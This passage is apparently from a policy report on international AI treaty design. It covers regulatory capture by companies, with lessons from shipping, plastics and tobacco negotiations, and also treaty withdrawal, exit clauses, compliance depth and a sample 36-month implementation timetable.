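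Panel members should therefore serve a single four-year term, so that nobody has to please a government to keep the job, and a quarter of the seats should fall vacant each year. The parties should be able to dismiss a member only for hiding an interest, leaking secrets, serious misconduct or persistent absence. Three judges from different countries would hear the case and publish their reasons, and the parties could act only if the judges had found against the member. In urgent cases, the judges could suspend a member's access to secret material for up to 60 days while they investigated.

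## Preventing capture and recognising it

Capture means that a rule-making body consistently serves the interests of those it regulates instead of carrying out its mandate. An organisation can be captured even if everyone on its expert panel is independent. Capture threatens a treaty's durability, because a state that keeps its promises has little reason to stay if the rules mainly protect another country's companies. But precautions against capture can make ratification less likely if they drive away companies whose support governments need.

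In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues set two conditions for capture: the outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it. A rule that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture if it serves the public interest. The first condition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest is. In 17 interviews in early 2024, AI policy experts named 14 different goals for regulation. A treaty body is easier to judge because critics can compare its decisions with the treaty's text, provided the text is more specific than a general commitment to safe and beneficial AI.

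In the classic account of capture, big companies ask for heavy regulation that their smaller rivals cannot afford. Most of the experts interviewed were more worried about weak rules or none, and competition came up in only three interviews.

### How companies gain influence

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Companies can steer officials towards some risks and away from others, or persuade them to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. McNeil's *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance* lists drafting committees, expert groups and business reports among the places where technology companies do this at the OECD. By the time a treaty body asks for comments on a draft, the options that companies disliked most may already be gone.

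Companies can also influence officials by controlling information. They can withhold test results, publish only flattering ones, or make an argument too technical for officials to follow. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that this was like arguing with the military about its own statistics.

Funding can affect research that looks independent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. Readers could not take those interests into account, though the affiliations do not show that the article was wrong. Companies can also fund academics who already agree with them, which gives one side of the debate more staff and computing power without changing anyone's mind.

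People also move between jobs in government and industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticised the technology industry, co-founded the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption for the company in the EU's AI Act. A treaty inspector who hoped for a job at a developer might treat it leniently without anyone asking her to.

The last two routes run through national governments. Companies can place employees in a country's delegation, and at home they can lobby legislators, pay for election campaigns and threaten to fight ratification.

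### Counting company delegates at the shipping talks

Seats in delegations are the easiest of these routes to measure. The think tank InfluenceMap studied the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Its report, *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), found that 31 per cent of nations had direct business interests in their delegations at a recent meeting of the agency's environment committee. DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry* (2017) gave the figure as 31 of 100 member states, and named the shipping company Cosco and the mining company Vale as regular advisers to China and Brazil. InfluenceMap concluded that the industry had captured the process. The IMO's secretary-general, Kitack Lim, rejected the report and said the agency's approach was transparent and inclusive, according to Marine Link's *IMO Contests ‘Corporate Capture’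 Report* (2017).

Later events do not fit the accusation very well. Six months after the report, the IMO set a non-binding target of at least halving shipping's emissions by 2050. In October 2025, member states postponed a decision on charging ships for their emissions. The US government had campaigned against the charge, while the International Chamber of Shipping, which InfluenceMap had accused of leading the opposition to climate rules, supported it.

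A count of delegates also hides differences between companies. InfluenceMap itself noted that Maersk, one of the largest shipping companies, appeared to favour ambitious climate rules. Prehn (2025), who used to work with a Danish maritime trade association, questions the common view that powerful states and large companies control the IMO's decisions. *Navigating Norms and Invisible Rules*, based on interviews and observation at the IMO, argues that each forum's unwritten customs affect how much power business has there. The same number of company advisers could therefore have much more influence in one organisation than in another.

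### Counting lobbyists at the plastics talks

The Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), a campaign group, counts fossil fuel and chemical industry lobbyists at the UN talks on a plastics treaty. It found 143 at the third round, 36 per cent more than at the second (CIEL, 2023). It found 220 at the fifth round (CIEL, *Fossil Fuel Lobbyists Flood Final Scheduled Round of Global Plastics Treaty Negotiations*, 2024) and 234 when that round resumed in August 2025.

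| Round | Lobbyists | Lobbyists inside national delegations |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi, November 2023 | 143 | Some in six delegations |
| Busan, November 2024 | 220 | 17 people |
| Geneva, August 2025 | 234 | 19 people |

Changemakr reported that most of the lobbyists in Busan were observers with trade associations. In Geneva, Egypt's delegation included six lobbyists and China's three, and CIEL calculated that the lobbyists outnumbered the combined delegations of the EU and its 27 member states. CIEL relies on people to disclose their own ties to industry and leaves out consumer goods and waste companies, so its figures are probably too low. But the UN put total attendance in Geneva at more than 2,600, so lobbyists made up only about 9 per cent of attendees.

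The Geneva talks on a plastics treaty ended without an agreement. Planet Tracker's *Global Plastics Treaty Talks End Without an Agreement* calls the process captured and reports that the last draft had no measures to reduce plastic production, though more than 100 countries had wanted them. Rachel Radvany of CIEL told The Independent that lobbyists were working "in lockstep with petrostates". That may be true, but oil-producing governments already had strong reasons to oppose production limits. Because the talks worked by consensus, a few governments could block a deal, and the result might have been the same with no lobbyists present.

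Such counts are good evidence of who has access and whether it is growing. They can also show that a small country's two diplomats face a roomful of specialists. But they do not show what the lobbyists asked for or whether any government changed its position as a result. The ozone treaty's technology panel included many company engineers even in years when the parties repeatedly tightened their controls. An AI treaty's secretariat could learn more by recording which delegation proposed each change to a draft. If delegations also published their members' employers, researchers could check whether delegations with company staff proposed weaker rules than delegations from similar countries without them.

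### The tobacco treaty's defence

The WHO's tobacco convention is designed to keep the industry out of tobacco policy. Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, describe the convention as the only treaty of its kind that explicitly aims to manage the risks from one named industry.

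WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* (2008) set out the details. They encourage parties to act but do not bind them. They start from the principle that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. They recommend that officials deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. The same rules apply to state-owned companies. Other recommendations cover all six routes of influence.

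| Route | What the tobacco guidelines recommend | Whether an AI treaty could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Make companies report on production, marketing and lobbying, with penalties for false information | Yes, with the results of safety tests added |
| Agenda-setting | Refuse laws that the industry helped to draft, and voluntary codes offered in place of law | In part: officials could read company drafts if they published them |
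| National delegations | Nominate nobody who works for the industry | Yes, with engineers appearing as witnesses instead |
| Funding | Accept no payments, gifts or services | Yes for treaty bodies, but universities would need another source of computing power |
| Staff moves | Make officials declare past industry jobs and plans to take new ones | Yes, with a waiting period for senior staff |
| Pressure at home | Ban political contributions or require full disclosure | Probably only disclosure in the United States, where the constitution protects much political spending |

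The guidelines keep companies away from decisions but still require them to supply information. That distinction would be useful for AI, though an AI treaty would need far more from companies. Health officials can buy cigarettes in a shop and send them to a laboratory, but officials under an AI treaty could not buy an unreleased model, so "strictly necessary" contact with a frontier developer might mean weekly meetings.

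The principle of irreconcilable conflict is also hard to apply to AI. It nearly fits a treaty that halts development, but under a licensing treaty governments would want developers to keep selling models that pass the tests.

### How well Article 5.3 has worked

Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, checked 155 parties against 24 of the recommendations and found that they had implemented only 16 per cent. Yet 104 of the parties had told the WHO that they were taking measures under Article 5.3, so governments' own reports gave a much better impression. The researchers received only 15 replies to their questions and may have missed informal measures, but they also gave full credit for partial ones.

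Most of the new measures applied only to health ministries, so companies could lobby a finance or agriculture ministry instead. Before the treaty's conference in November 2025, Honduras's foreign affairs ministry invited British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International to a meeting to coordinate the country's position, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*. Brazilian politicians and tobacco industry representatives travelled to Geneva, where they were refused entry to the conference but met their country's ambassador several times. Industry-funded groups campaigned on behalf of people who vape.

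*‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reported that that conference put off some decisions after political stand-offs between countries. Gan Quan, of the public health organisation Vital Strategies, called the composition of delegations "a bit out of control". The industry replied that open discussion with everyone affected would reduce the controversy, according to Tobacco Reporter's *HPW Says ‘Industry Interference’ Stalled COP Decisions*.

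Protection can also disappear when a government changes. Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*, a civil society index, found that interference had worsened in 46 of 100 countries and eased in 34. New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd in two years, according to Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index*. The index criticised New Zealand's government for repealing strong tobacco laws and using industry arguments to justify the repeal. The responsible minister, Costello, said the industry had no involvement in the government's policies.

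Interference seems to go with weaker policy. In *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared 30 countries and found that those scoring ten points higher on the 100-point interference index scored about 0.9 points lower for their tobacco controls, on a scale from 6 to 29. The difference is small, and causation could run the other way if governments that care little about smoking also make no effort to keep the industry out.

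The treaty has still achieved a lot. By 2024, 107 countries had reached the highest level of implementation in at least two policy areas, according to *The policy implementation playbook*. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Article 5.3. An AI treaty should copy the ban on company staff in delegations and apply its rules to every ministry, especially those for trade, industry and defence. It should not copy the near-ban on contact with companies, because officials would have to break it to do their jobs.

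### The WHO's rules for everyone else

The WHO judges its relationships with other outside bodies case by case. The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) covers NGOs, companies, foundations and universities. The WHO collects information about an organisation, assesses the risks of working with it and enters it in a register. The risks include undue influence on standards, an implied endorsement of a product and an advantage over competitors. The framework defines a conflict of interest as a risk of improper action, not proof of it, so officials can discuss a conflict without accusing anyone.

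Two of the WHO's rules would be especially useful for AI. The first stops companies from speaking through other groups. The WHO treats an NGO or university as a company if a company has enough influence over it, through money or a part in its decisions. An AI treaty would have to apply such a rule with judgement. If the treaty counted as industry every group that got more than a quarter of its income from developers or their staff, it would include the evaluator Transluce, because of donations from developers' staff. The secretariat should also look at who controls a group's decisions.

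The second separates hearings from consultations. At a hearing, outsiders present evidence and answer questions but do not join a debate. A consultation is an exchange of views. A treaty body could use hearings to question developers about a proposed computing limit, and consultations to work out how to fill in a form.

Global Policy Forum's *FENSA* calls the WHO's framework for dealing with outside bodies the first in the UN system to cover all types of contact with them. It also reports criticism that the framework's principle of "inclusiveness" puts businesses on the same footing as public-interest groups. G2H2 quotes a passage in which the WHO promises "particular caution" towards companies whose activities harm health, but this leaves a lot to officials' discretion. A new AI secretariat with a dozen staff could not investigate hundreds of organisations properly, so it should start with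 those that want a seat, a contract or access to confidential drafts.

### AI companies' influence on new rules

AI companies already have far more lobbyists than their critics. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77 per cent of the registered meetings that senior European Commission members held on AI were with industry. Even so, most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had captured American AI policy.

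Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They examined 100 articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three AI summits, and found 249 instances that fitted known patterns of capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. Such claims serve companies' interests, but some people sincerely believe them, and a few may be true. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as a measure of how often they succeed.

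Political spending has grown since then. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". It later helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group also backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said it had raised $125 million in 2025, and it argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and said AI companies had a responsibility to help the technology serve the public.

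The industry is therefore unevenly divided, since Leading the Future had raised about six times as much as Anthropic gave. Senators who favour regulation may also come to depend on a developer's money, and could then find it harder to oppose that developer's version of a rule. Companies could prevent American ratification without winning over most of the Senate, because 34 senators can block a treaty.

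Anthropic also wrote its own bill and circulated a confidential draft in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* by The Next Web. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

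The draft gave the government less power to block releases than Anthropic's public position had suggested. Wei and colleagues similarly noted that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. The draft was not capture, because Congress had not adopted it. Companies have a right to suggest laws, and their proposals may be better informed than a legislator's first attempt. The secrecy was the bigger problem, because critics could respond only after a leak. Under an AI treaty, any delegation that receives draft text from a company should have to publish it under the company's name before proposing it.

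### A test using adopted comments

Suppose a treaty's technical body publishes a draft rule on testing models. Companies send 40 comments and the body adopts 24 (60 per cent). Civil society groups send 30 and it adopts six (20 per cent). If both groups' comments were equally likely to be adopted, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. But the two groups may have asked for different things. The table shows two ways these totals could arise.

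| | Company comments adopted | Civil society comments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: corrections of errors | 24 of 32 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Case A: changes to what the rule requires | 0 of 8 | 0 of 22 |
| Case B: corrections of errors | 12 of 16 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Case B: changes to what the rule requires | 12 of 24 (50%) | 0 of 22 |

In case A, the body treats companies and civil society the same, and companies do better only because they send more corrections. In case B, it accepts half of the companies' requests to change the rule's requirements and none of civil society's, which is much more worrying.

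Case B still does not prove capture. The companies' 12 changes might make the rule stricter, or governments and independent experts might have asked for the same ones. One change, such as raising a computing limit, could also matter more than all the others combined.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments on AI sent to American agencies. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. A treaty body should therefore not assume that company comments are better supported. However, a company's most useful evidence may be its own test data, which a count of citations would miss.

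A low adoption rate does not rule out capture either. If companies shaped the draft before it was published, they might have little left to ask for.

A proposal should count as "adopted" only if it changes the binding text. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 American rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no such change. The evidence of capture would be strong if, over several rules, the body accepted company proposals that weakened the treaty's protections, against independent advice and without a convincing reason.

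### When a treaty body ignores the advice it collects

A body that adopted only one comment out of 70 might be wasting everyone's time, even though it would look safe from capture. Love argues that American agencies mention comments they reject partly to protect their rules in court. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) warns that inviting each type of participant can become a box-ticking exercise, and that governments and large companies may make the real decisions elsewhere if a forum has no power. A body that ignores the advice it receives in public can therefore encourage participants to lobby privately.

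Fear of capture can also make officials reject good advice. If engineers point out that a test gives false results on a certain type of chip, the technical body should fix the test even if every developer benefits. Companies can exploit this fear. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how industry interests accuse regulators of capture to oppose regulation.

Once a year, an outside reviewer could take a random sample of, say, 20 rejected comments and publish a judgement on whether the treaty body's reasons for rejecting them were sound. A quota for adopted comments would not help, because groups could split their submissions into dozens of trivial corrections. The reviewer could also look for the other warning signs below.

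| Warning sign | What to check first | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are the only source for an important finding | Whether anyone else could have measured it | Pay an independent team to repeat the test |
| Options that companies dislike disappear before the first public draft | Whether governments had already rejected them | Publish early option papers and all company drafts |
| More company staff join national delegations | What those delegations proposed | Bar them from delegations and hear them as witnesses |
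| Groups that look independent repeat one company's arguments | Who funds and controls them | Count them as industry when allocating seats |
| Inspectors often leave to work for developers | Whether they handled those developers' cases | A paid waiting period, and a review of their recent decisions |
| A government reverses its position after heavy company spending at home | Whether an election or new evidence explains it | Disclosure of meetings and political spending |
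| Company requests repeatedly weaken rules against expert advice | The reasons given, and who else made the same requests | Reopen the rule and have different experts review it |
| Hardly any outside advice changes a text | Whether the advice was relevant and on time | Earlier consultation, and a new decision on wrongly rejected comments |

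## Keeping the agreement in force through its first years

Even a treaty body that avoids capture can fail if the states it depends on lose interest. A government may sign but never ratify, withdraw after ratifying, or remain a party but stop paying or secretly break the rules. Companies and civil society can influence all of these decisions, though it is hard to measure how much.

### How young treaties fail

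The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, began work in 1920 without the United States because the Senate had rejected the treaty that founded it. Germany, Japan and Italy left in the 1930s. The League had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in 1946, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*

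Members can also weaken an organisation without leaving it. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes how the United States has delayed or withheld its UN dues and blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. That body has for years been unable to rule on appeals. A UN member normally loses its vote in the General Assembly only once it owes two full years of contributions, and an AI inspectorate with no savings could collapse before then. The treaty could require members to pay the first two years' contributions in advance and let senior officials stay in post for up to a year if the parties cannot agree on successors.

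A rule can also become useless even if everyone obeys it. The parties can lower an outdated computing limit through something like the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, but a fundamental change in training methods would be harder to handle. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, assumes that frontier training will continue to need huge, visible data centres. He accepts that his proposals would be much less convincing if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

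Quiet non-compliance is the hardest failure to recognise early. A late declaration may mean that a ministry is struggling with new paperwork or hiding something. Short deadlines for replying to concerns help tell these apart, since a government with an innocent explanation can usually give it quickly. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to answer it.

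### How often states leave

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) used records from the UN and other organisations to count 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5 per cent) had ever lost a party through withdrawal. The count includes some routine exits, such as a foreign ministry withdrawing from obsolete agreements, but it leaves out threats to leave and notices that governments cancelled before they took effect.

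Older treaties were more likely to have lost a party, and 14 per cent of those from 1945 to 1949 had done so. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, but older treaties have also had more time to lose a party, so the figures do not show that a treaty's first years are safe.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied withdrawals from international organisations rather than treaties. Using press reports and archives, they found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About half of the states that left later came back, and governments carried out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. States were most likely to withdraw when their preferences had moved away from other members' or when they were losing power and so had reason to bargain hard before they grew weaker. Under an AI treaty, the United States might threaten to leave as Chinese developers caught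 up, while the threat still carried weight.

Such threats sometimes work. In 2018, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, then stayed after winning lower costs. Most organisations require six months' to a year's notice of withdrawal, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the other members to use that time to negotiate. They also recommend regular reviews where all members can raise complaints together, rather than answering each demand separately. Such reviews would be useful for an AI treaty, because otherwise a developer could ask its government to threaten withdrawal whenever it wanted a looser rule.

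It is less clear whether strict enforcement drives states away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. Their 2024 article cites one study that found more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority and another that found no relationship.

The same article tests whether withdrawals lead to the death of organisations. It uses survival analysis, a method for estimating what changes the risk of death over time, on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, with an extension to 2020. On average, a withdrawal did not change the risk. The risk rose when a founding member left, but the departure of an economically powerful member was associated with survival. The case studies suggest that a powerful member's exit can prompt reforms or bring the remaining members together.

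The United States and China would probably be both founders and powerful members of an AI treaty, so these findings lead to opposite predictions. The more pessimistic one seems more relevant. The remaining parties might unite after an American exit, but they could no longer inspect most of the world's leading developers. Other countries might also leave. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. The article also cites research showing that young and small organisations are more likely to die, and a new AI body would be young and might well be small.

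### Time limits, exit clauses and escape clauses

Negotiators can decide how hard the treaty is to leave, but Helfer explains that both easy and strict exit clauses carry risks. An easy exit encourages more states to join and may help them accept deeper commitments, but it also gives each party less reason to invest in complying, because its partners might soon leave. A very strict clause can prevent agreement, or lead states to break the treaty when complying becomes more burdensome than they expected.

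Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements registered with the UN on economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a fixed end date. Seventy per cent of all the agreements in the sample had a withdrawal clause, but only 19 per cent had an escape clause, which lets a party temporarily suspend a duty without leaving. Koremenos argues that states choose such terms deliberately, as insurance against outcomes they cannot foresee.

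A fixed term may also make a treaty easier to conclude. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and its parties made it permanent in 1995. *Networked Nonproliferation* describes a real fear beforehand that the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, would prevent the extension.

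An end date would be dangerous for a halt on AI development, since companies could stockpile chips and prepare training runs for the day after the halt expired. A safer design would make the treaty permanent and put time limits on the arrangements negotiators are least sure about, such as the advisory councils.

The treaty could also bar early exits. Under the Paris climate agreement, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor brought the country back after 107 days. The clause gave less protection the second time, when the United States left in January 2026 after only a year's notice. A similar clause in an AI treaty could keep a country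 in the treaty until a hostile government leaves office, but that government could still refuse to pay or to admit inspectors.

Scher and colleagues' draft has unlimited duration and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the precedents they found. The requirement follows from their view that no state can safely be left free to build superintelligence. However, it would be hard to get through the US Senate, and a state determined to leave would probably ignore it. It would also be far too severe for a treaty that covers only licensing or incident reporting.

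An escape clause would suit some AI obligations better than others. A party whose testing centre had suffered a cyberattack could reasonably suspend its reporting deadlines for 60 days, but no party should be able to suspend the computing limit, even for a day.

### Why perfect compliance may mean little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warn that a high compliance rate may only show that a treaty requires little, so a high rate at the AI treaty's first review would not necessarily be good news. They compare states to a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals, because it now plays easier music. They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

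Suppose AI developers already give outside testers 20 days with each new model. If a treaty required 14 days, every developer would already comply, and the treaty would change nothing. If it required 60 days, and half the developers complied while the rest gave 40, the compliance rate would be only 50 per cent. But testers would get 50 days on average, two and a half times as long as before.

Deeper treaties also need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without a treaty, and that punish cheating by suspending cooperation. A two-period suspension is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Even permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but an AI treaty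 would have the same problem, because a government would gain far more from secretly breaking a halt than from hiding an incident report.

Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who thought most violations come from unclear rules, limited capacity or changed circumstances. On that view, advice and openness work better than punishment, which can set off a cycle of retaliation. Each side may be right about different treaties. Companies and independent experts can help with unclear rules and weak testing centres, but only states can penalize deliberate cheating.

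Before the treaty takes effect, the expert panel should record developers' current practices and plans, such as how long they test models and how much computing they plan to use. Without this baseline, the parties could not tell at the first review whether the treaty had changed anything. Companies would have to supply much of the information, and some might exaggerate their plans to make later restraint look impressive. The panel could check the plans against chip orders and power contracts.

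### The chance that both indispensable parties stay

Suppose a treaty cannot survive without the United States and China, and each has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, whatever the other does. The chance that both stay for one year is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. The chance that both are still members after five years is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent.

| Yearly chance of leaving | Chance that both remain after five years |
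|---|---|
| 5% for each | 60% |
| 3% for each | 74% |
| 3% for one and 5% for the other | 66% |
| 7% for one and 5% for the other | 54% |

These rates are assumptions, and they are far higher than the historical average. In most of Helfer's five-year periods, withdrawals came to roughly 1 per cent of all ratifications up to that point. But most treaties require much less of great powers than an AI treaty might. The two countries' decisions also might not be independent. If the same crises always made both withdraw together, the chance that both remain for five years, at a 5 per cent annual withdrawal rate, would be 77 per cent instead of 60.

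The research above does not show how participation by companies or civil society would change these numbers. Helfer, Koremenos, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied other questions, and there is little evidence on participation itself. The International Labour Organization has lasted for more than a century with employers' and workers' delegates voting, but a single case proves little, and the United States left it for a time partly over who those delegates represented. A proper test would compare organisations of similar age, size and purpose, and allow for the possibility that governments mostly admit outsiders to organisations they already trust.

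Some forms of participation may still help. Helfer lists changes in what domestic interest groups want among the causes of withdrawal. If engineers can report that a test has become pointless, the parties can fix the test before companies start lobbying their governments to leave. Membership can also bring benefits that companies would not want to lose. In Belfield's scheme, only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips, so a company that relied on imports would want its government to stay. This incentive would be weaker in a country that could make its own chips.

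Requiring consultation before withdrawal might also help. Governments that leave ILO conventions often consult employers and workers first, then explain their reasons. An AI treaty could require a government to ask both advisory councils for their views and publish the answers before giving notice of withdrawal. A determined president could still withdraw, but legislators would learn which companies wanted the country to stay in the treaty.

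Other forms of participation could raise the risk. An industry that opposes the treaty's main purpose could use its council seats to learn about new rules early, organise opposition in several countries at once and present its objections as the treaty's own expert advice. It would lobby anyway, but council seats would make lobbying easier. If the treaty imposes a halt, negotiators should therefore give seats to data-centre operators and chip makers, and hear frontier developers only as witnesses. Public complaints could also raise the risk if nearly all were about American companies, because senators could say the treaty punished openness.

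### Temporary bodies and staged commitments

A preparatory commission can do a great deal before its treaty enters into force. The commission for the nuclear test ban runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests. But useful interim work may make ratification seem less urgent, and temporary arrangements can last for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

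An AI treaty's first advisory councils should expire on a set date, such as 24 months after signing. The conference of parties could renew them by a simple majority, change their membership or let them end. The two councils should be renewed or ended together, so that governments cannot keep the companies while dropping the civil society groups that criticize them.

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to their agreement in six stages, which they present as a hypothetical scenario.

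| Stage | What governments do |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China issue a joint declaration, start tracking chips and hold first talks with other governments and stakeholders |
| 2 | The two countries exchange confidential information about powerful systems and give notice of large training runs |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect |
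| 5 | Countries work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous |
| 6 | They build it safely |

If talks broke down at stage three, the two governments would still have secure communication channels and some experience of sharing information. But the scenario has no dates and no conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so a government could stay at stage two indefinitely while claiming progress. The scenario also mentions stakeholders only at the start. Notices of large training runs would depend on companies' plans, so companies should have a defined role by stage two at the latest.

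Belfield's route starts with national regulation instead of a deal between two rivals. Government AI safety institutes would first test models and work together as a network, then use international summits to agree on safeguards. Monitoring and trial inspections would come later. More countries could take part from the start, but he expects the process to take years or even decades.

Informal workshops are enough until states start drafting rules that companies must carry out. From then on, participation should be formal, and both councils should have members, deadlines and a right to written replies.

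### When companies merge, fail or fall behind

Council seats should belong to categories, such as frontier developers or chip makers, because a list of named companies would soon be out of date. The secretariat should check once a year whether each member still qualifies. It could define a frontier developer as a company that has trained one of the ten most capable models of the past 18 months, as measured by tests that the expert panel chooses.

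If two members merge, the new company should keep one seat, and the other should go to a reserve member chosen in advance. A foreign buyer could also take its own country over the limit of five seats. In that case, the company could finish its term but not renew it.

A developer that falls behind should also finish its two-year term, since removing it suddenly would discard useful experience. But its interests may have changed, and it might now support a stricter limit because that would hold back the leaders. The council should therefore publish members' current products and plans beside their advice.

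Bankruptcy is more dangerous, because a failed developer's creditors could sell its model weights, chips and safety records to anyone. National laws that carry out the treaty should require the company to notify regulators before any sale and preserve its records. They should also let the government block a transfer to a buyer outside the treaty.

### A timetable for the first 36 months

This sample timetable for a licensing treaty starts at signing. It assumes the treaty enters into force in month 20, the same time the EU took to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention.

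| Months | Main work | Who is consulted | Who decides | What triggers revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Set up the preparatory commission, expert panel and interim councils | Companies, civil society and universities, which nominate members | Signatory states | A council still lacks half its members in month 3 |
| 4–9 | Draft tests and forms, record what developers already do, and hold trial inspections | Both councils, the panel and data-centre operators | Preparatory commission | Inspectors miss a planted violation or expose a trade secret |
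| 10–19 | Seek ratification and publish advice on the draft rules | Legislators hear companies, unions, campaign groups and experts | National governments and legislatures | The same rule causes trouble in two or more essential states |
| 20–24 | Hold the first conference, adopt the rules, and renew or end the interim councils | Both councils, at a joint meeting | Conference of parties | The treaty is not in force by month 24, or the councils' mandates run out |
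| 25–33 | Begin regular inspections and check the computing limit every six months | The panel, evaluators and both councils | Executive council on inspections, and the parties on the limit | A model below the limit fails a safety test, or a party is six months behind on its dues |
| 34–36 | Hold the first formal review | Anyone may submit evidence, and both councils reply to the panel's report | Conference of parties | Developers' conduct has hardly changed from the baseline |

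Scher and colleagues would hold their first review three years after entry into force, though they accept that this may be too slow. The timetable above allows only nine months of regular inspections before the review begins, which is a short time to judge an inspectorate. But if the treaty is not working, governments will find out before its rules are badly out of date.

If the treaty is not in force by month 24, the signatories should meet to decide what to do. They could apply some parts provisionally, as the Vienna Convention allows, starting with incident reports and notices of large training runs. They could also extend the interim councils for six months, but a second extension should require a two-thirds vote.

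A trigger should put the problem on the agenda within 60 days but should not automatically change any rule. If late payment automatically suspended inspections, for instance, a government could escape them by refusing to pay. Except in an emergency, the expert panel should publish its findings before the parties decide, and both councils should have 30 days to comment.
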